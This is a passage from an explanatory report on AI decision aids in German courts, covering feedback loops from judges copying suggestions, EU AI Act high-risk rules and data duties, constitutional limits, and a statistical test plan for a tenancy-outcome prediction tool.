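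$$x = s + (1 - s) \times 0.6.$$

With $s$ at 0.5, it rises from 60% to 80%. The law and the flights have not changed, but one passenger in five now loses a case that an independent judge would have decided in their favour.

If $s$ stays at 0.5, the share of dismissals stays at 80%, however often the developer retrains the program. The share keeps rising only if judges trust the program more as its data becomes more one-sided. If judges accepted the suggestion to dismiss at a rate equal to the share of dismissals in the previous rulings, dismissals would rise to 84% in the first round, 94% in the second and 97% in the third.

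The loop also makes the program look better than it is. Its suggestions matched 60% of the rulings when it was new and 80% after one round, because judges copied them. A developer who tests the program on recent rulings would conclude that it has improved.

An appeal could break the loop, but a single passenger's claim is normally too small for an appeal unless the local court allows one. A change in the law can also break it, as happened in Stuttgart when the 2023 rulings required the judges to redefine their groups. Settlements offer limited protection, because if OLGA's estimate persuades an owner to accept €1,500, a later study of settlements would partly measure OLGA's formula.

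Nobody has shown that such a loop is already distorting German rulings, and most of these tools are too new to have had much effect. Judges also copied their own text blocks long before AI, but one judge's habits used to stay in one office. The scale is larger now because four states are working on MAKI together.

Courts could prevent much of the damage by recording, for every ruling, whether the judge saw a suggestion and what it was. Developers could then leave out copied passages or give them less weight. Judges could also decide a small random share of cases without the tool, perhaps one in 20. With 15,000 cases a year, Frankfurt would have 750 independent rulings, enough to notice if dismissals had risen from 60% to 80%. Courts could also use those cases to measure how much time the tool saves. Courts have to start keeping these records when they introduce the tool, because afterwards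 nobody can tell from a judgment which paragraphs the judge wrote and which the judge only accepted.

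## Legal duties and tests before use

From December 2027, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will require providers of many AI systems for courts to examine their data for harmful biases. They must pay special attention to systems whose output influences their later input, such as a program that learns from rulings it was used to draft. These duties are among the detailed requirements the Act sets for systems it classifies as high-risk. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name.

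### Which court uses are high-risk

Point 8(a) of *Annex III* to the Act covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and the law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. The text joins research and application with "and", but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat either as enough. Under the draft, having a person take the final decision doesn't change the classification, so the German ministries' assurance that judges decide every case doesn't exempt their tools.

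The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out four grounds on which a provider can exempt a listed system. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already completed, or prepares for an assessment. It can also qualify if it detects patterns in past decisions or departures from those patterns, as long as it doesn't replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Providers can't exempt a system that profiles people, for example by estimating how reliable a tenant is. They assess their own systems, but must document the assessment and register the system.

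The table applies these rules to common tasks, following the examples in the draft.

| Task for a court | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Removing names from rulings | Not high-risk |
| Building a timeline from the evidence in a file | Not high-risk |
| Searching a case-law database and summarising the results | Exempt |
| Sorting new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt |
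| Checking a judge's draft for facts it doesn't address | Exempt |
| Extracting facts and grouping similar claims, and nothing else | Could be exempt |
| Recommending whether a claim is admissible | High-risk |
| Choosing precedents to fit the facts and suggesting how they apply | High-risk |
| Drafting the reasons or the decision | High-risk |

The European Commission assesses a system's functions together, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk classification by splitting the system into harmless parts. For example, the Commission considers a tool for repetitive cases high-risk if it extracts facts, groups similar claims, finds earlier decisions and suggests text blocks. Several of the German tools for mass claims combine functions in this way.

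Research assistants are harder to classify. The draft exempts a search engine that accepts everyday language and summarises what it finds, but a system that draws legal conclusions from several sources is likely to be high-risk. An assistant built on retrieval-augmented generation can do both. When a judge enters the facts of a case and asks how the law applies, the high-risk classification seems more convincing.

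The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. Gowling WLG, a law firm, notes that the consultation was open until 23 June and that even the final guidelines won't be binding unless the EU's Court of Justice affirms them. In September the Commission's help page for the Act, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, still referred to a draft.

Tools for the parties and their lawyers fall outside point 8(a), because these people don't act on behalf of a court. The rules on data quality therefore protect the tenant in Leipzig only if the court uses the tool. The reason for the distinction is that judges, unlike lawyers, exercise state power. But a judge can compare a misleading estimate with hundreds of earlier cases, while the tenant has no such reference.

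### The postponement to December 2027

The requirements for systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

Systems already in use on that date have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Courts presumably count as public authorities, so a German court could use an existing tool for almost four more years before its data had to meet the Act's standards. It is unclear whether new search criteria, like those the Stuttgart judges needed after the 2023 rulings, would count as a significant change.

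### What Article 10 requires of the data

Article 10 applies to the data that developers use for training, validation and testing. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data must be relevant to the system's purpose, "sufficiently representative" for it and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Developers must also consider the place and setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires.

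The summary at the top of the same page leaves out both qualifications, "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible", and describes the data as representative and free of errors. A provider can defend some wrong labels in a dataset of court decisions by showing that it did its best to find them. But "to the best extent possible" does not appear to apply to representativeness, so a lack of better data would not excuse an unrepresentative dataset. The Act gives no figure for "sufficiently", so an authority or a court will have to decide what it means for each purpose.

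Providers must also manage their data in a way that suits the system's purpose, which includes recording where the data came from, how they labelled and cleaned the data, and what they assume the data measure. They must identify any gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. The technical documentation must be ready before the system goes on the market or into service, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal agency.

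### Human oversight and the German constitution

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system.

The article sets no test of whether oversight works. DLA Piper, another law firm, advises recording and analysing every case where a person overrides the system. This is useful, but a low number of overrides could mean either that the tool is good or that judges have stopped checking it. Testing judges on closed case files with deliberately wrong suggestions would help a court tell the two apart.

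Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, also limits how courts can use AI. It entrusts judicial power to judges (Article 92) and makes them independent and subject only to the law (Article 97). It gives everyone the right to a judge assigned to their case by general rules (Article 101) and the right to be heard in court (Article 103). A program therefore can't take over the decision, and a ministry can't order judges to follow the program's suggestions. The right to be heard obliges the court to consider what the parties submit. In the thunderstorm case, a judge who relied on the passages the software highlighted and never read page 60 of the passenger's submission might violate that right, even if the software worked as its developer intended. None of these articles forbids judges from using AI as an aid.

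### A tenancy tool under Article 10

Suppose a company trains a tool on 3,000 published tenancy rulings and offers it to local courts. The tool reads the landlord's claim and the tenant's reply and estimates the landlord's chance of success. Judges use the estimate when they propose a settlement. Under the draft guidelines, the tool is very likely a high-risk system because it helps a judge apply the law to the facts of a case.

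| Subject | What the company could document | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The databases, courts and years of the 3,000 rulings | Why judges released these rulings and not others |
| Labels | Who or what assigned them, and the error rate in a hand-checked sample | What a court would have decided in disputes that settled |
| Assumptions | That a judge's summary of the facts can stand in for the parties' briefs | How much accuracy the tool loses on real briefs |
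| Representativeness | The number of rulings for each court, year and type of claim | How often claims succeed in unpublished rulings |
| Gaps | Which local courts have published no tenancy rulings | How those courts decide |

The company could fill in the middle column in a few weeks, which would be more than many corpora offer. But the right-hand column contains what a judge most needs to know about the estimate. The company also can't correct the success rate with weights, because nobody knows what share of wins and losses the courts publish. It could hardly show that 3,000 selected rulings are sufficiently representative for estimating the chances of an ordinary tenancy claim.

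The company could narrow the tool's purpose to showing judges published rulings with similar facts and the sums awarded, without estimating anything. Its advertising would also have to keep to that purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an annotated copy of the Act, includes the definition of "intended purpose", which covers promotional material as well as the instructions for use. If a company promises realistic odds in any rent dispute, it needs data that can support that claim.

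The other way is to obtain better data. Article 10 allows a combination of datasets to meet the standard, so the company could add a random sample of unpublished cases to its published ones. It could also use the sample to show an authority how the published rulings differ from the rest. The text of the Act doesn't require a complete, public collection of legal data, though Bitkom argues that the Act increasingly makes one a regulatory requirement for AI in the justice system.

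A state that develops its own system would have the same duties as the company, because the Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities. The state has an advantage, however, because its courts already hold the files.

### A test plan

The company should first write down a purpose precise enough for a test to prove the tool wrong. For example, the tool might use the claim and the reply to estimate how likely the local court is to award the landlord at least half of the sum claimed, if it decides the case by judgment. The Cologne case would count as a "no", because the landlord got €800 of €2,400. Before anyone runs the test, the company should also set the result that the tool has to reach.

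Next, court staff draw tenancy cases at random from the registers of local courts across the country, whether or not the rulings were published, until they have 400 that ended in a judgment. At German publication rates, nearly all of these will be unpublished. The staff also count the settled and withdrawn cases they draw. These have no judgment to test the tool against, but a judge should know if they make up half of all disputes.

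All 400 judgments must be later than the newest ruling in the training data. The tool receives only the briefs, so the input contains nothing from the judgment. Using unpublished files also helps, because a language model is very unlikely to have been trained on them.

Two lawyers then read each judgment and record the result without seeing the tool's estimate, and a third settles any disagreements. Most results should be easy to record because they depend on two sums of money, but counterclaims and partial judgments will cause some disagreements. The company reports how often the lawyers disagreed, and gives the tool's accuracy separately for the cases they agreed on and the cases they didn't.

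The company also breaks the results down by type of claim, such as unpaid rent, defects, eviction and deposits. If the tool will also cover appeals, the company needs a second sample from the regional courts. For comparison, experienced tenancy lawyers should make their own estimates from the same briefs. Watson and colleagues made such a comparison with two doctoral students, but a fair test would give the lawyers as much time as they would take for a client.

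### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the tool is right in 320 of the 400 cases, or 80%. The usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} \approx 0.039,$$

where $p$ is the measured accuracy and $n$ the number of cases. The true accuracy is therefore probably between 76% and 84%. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases, or 1,600. The total number of tenancy cases in Germany hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

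A test on 10,000 published rulings would have a margin of error of only 0.8 points, but that margin covers only chance, not any difference between published rulings and the cases courts hear. The 400 random cases are better evidence of how the tool will do in court.

Results for smaller groups are much less certain. If 40 of the 400 cases concern defects such as mould, and the tool is right in 80% of them, the margin is about 12 points. To get a margin of 4 points for each of four types of claim, the company would need 400 cases of each type, or 1,600 in all. The overall margin also grows, from 3.9 to about 5.5 points, if staff take 20 cases from each of 20 courts and the tool's results within a court are slightly alike (a correlation of 0.05).

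The company should also compare the accuracy with that of always giving the more common answer. If landlords win at least half of their claim in 78% of the sampled cases, a score of 80% is only two percentage points better than always predicting that outcome.

The company needs a different calculation for rare but serious mistakes. Suppose it tests the tool on 300 cases and never finds one in which the tool gave the landlord less than a 5% chance and the landlord then won completely. If the true rate of such failures is $f$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-f)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $f$ is about 1%. The test therefore can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly the same limit, and for 100 pairs it gives the 3% that Floro and colleagues reported after finding no missed citations. The figure of about 370 for the Swiss labels was higher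 because Buchholz used a stricter, two-sided interval.

At a failure rate of 1%, a tool that judges used in 10,000 cases a year could still fail badly in 100 of them. One failure among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

### When the tool should give no answer

A tool doesn't have to produce an estimate for every case. Some rules for withholding one follow directly from its purpose and data:

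- The case is outside the stated purpose, such as a dispute over a shop lease.
- The briefs lack a decisive fact, such as the date on which the tenant reported the mould.
- The law has changed since the last training ruling.
- The test included too few cases of this type, perhaps fewer than 50.

The company could also set a confidence limit below which the tool doesn't answer. If the tool answered only when it gave the landlord a chance above 70% or below 30%, it might answer 250 of the 400 test cases and get 220 right, or 88%. In the other 150, it would have got 100 right, or 67%. The company should report the number of unanswered cases along with the higher accuracy, because a tool could reach almost any score by answering only the easiest cases. The company also has to choose the limits on separate validation data, because trying several on the test cases and keeping the best one will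 overstate the tool's accuracy.

The French study of implicit citations shows the benefit and the drawback of such a rule. Floro and colleagues ranked their 1,015 pairs partly by how many language models classified each pair as an implicit citation. Among the top 200 pairs, 76% were real implicit citations, compared with 44% of all pairs. But those 200 contained only about 152 of the 450 real citations, so a researcher who checked only them would miss about two thirds of the total.

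A model's confidence alone is not a safe guide. A model trained on published rulings may assign high confidence to an answer because the rulings that would contradict it were never added to a database. The rule about too few test cases is essential because it depends on what the company has checked rather than on the model's confidence.

If most of the cases the tool leaves unanswered come from small courts or from tenants without a lawyer, it mainly helps people who already have better information. When the tool gives no estimate, the screen should show the reason, such as "too few comparable cases", so that a judge doesn't conclude that the claim is weak.

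### Cost and privacy

Preparing 400 unpublished cases would be a lot of work for a small company, but it is reasonable for a state that wants to use the tool in all its local courts. Courts may still object that they lack the staff. At three hours each, removing the names from the judgments alone would take 1,200 hours, or about nine months of one person's work. At an assumed €50 an hour, this would cost €60,000, less than half of what Brandenburg had spent on KAI by the end of 2024. Two lawyers who each spent 20 minutes on every judgment would add about 270 hours. The briefs are longer than the judgments and would probably cost more to anonymise.

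The privacy objection is stronger because a tenancy file may contain bank statements, photographs of a bedroom or a doctor's letter about a child's asthma. The parties gave these to a court to resolve a dispute, and a neighbour may still recognise them after their names are removed. Data protection law still applies under the AI Act, which gives companies no right to see court files.

Under Article 4a, which the European Union added in the 2026 amendment, a provider may use sensitive data such as health records to detect and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including anonymised or synthetic data, would not be enough. The provider must restrict access to the data, not pass them to others, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. This could let a provider check, for example, whether the tool disadvantages people with disabilities. Using such data for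 an ordinary accuracy test probably needs another legal basis.

An easier compromise is to test on anonymised judgments without the briefs. Since the 2017 ruling of the Federal Court of Justice, courts may send out anonymised copies of civil judgments that they haven't published. A company could ask for a random selection and measure how much the tool's accuracy drops on these judgments. The test would still rely on facts that a judge wrote up after deciding the case.

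### Testing inside the court

Keeping the files at the court avoids most of the privacy problem. The company gives the court a copy of the tool, and court staff run it on closed cases on the court's own computers. Lawyers employed by the court check the results, and the court releases only the totals. The files don't have to be anonymised, and the company can't adjust the tool to the test cases because it never sees them. The court should leave out totals for any group with only a few cases, since readers might otherwise work out who was involved.

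This works only if the software can run on the court's computers. Many of the strongest language models run only on their developers' servers, so the court would have to send whole files to an outside company or rent protected computing space.

The Act, in Osborne Clarke's copy, exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Running the tool on closed cases should therefore be easier to arrange than showing its estimates to judges in pending cases. It is also safer for the parties, because a wrong estimate can't affect a dispute that is already over.

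The main weakness is that outsiders can't check the work. A ministry that has paid for a tool and the judges who helped design it both have an interest in a good result. To make the result more credible, the court could publish the test plan in advance and let university researchers draw the sample and check some of the labels under a duty of confidentiality. It should also use new cases for each new version of the tool, because a developer who gets the totals back after every attempt can gradually fit the tool to the old cases.
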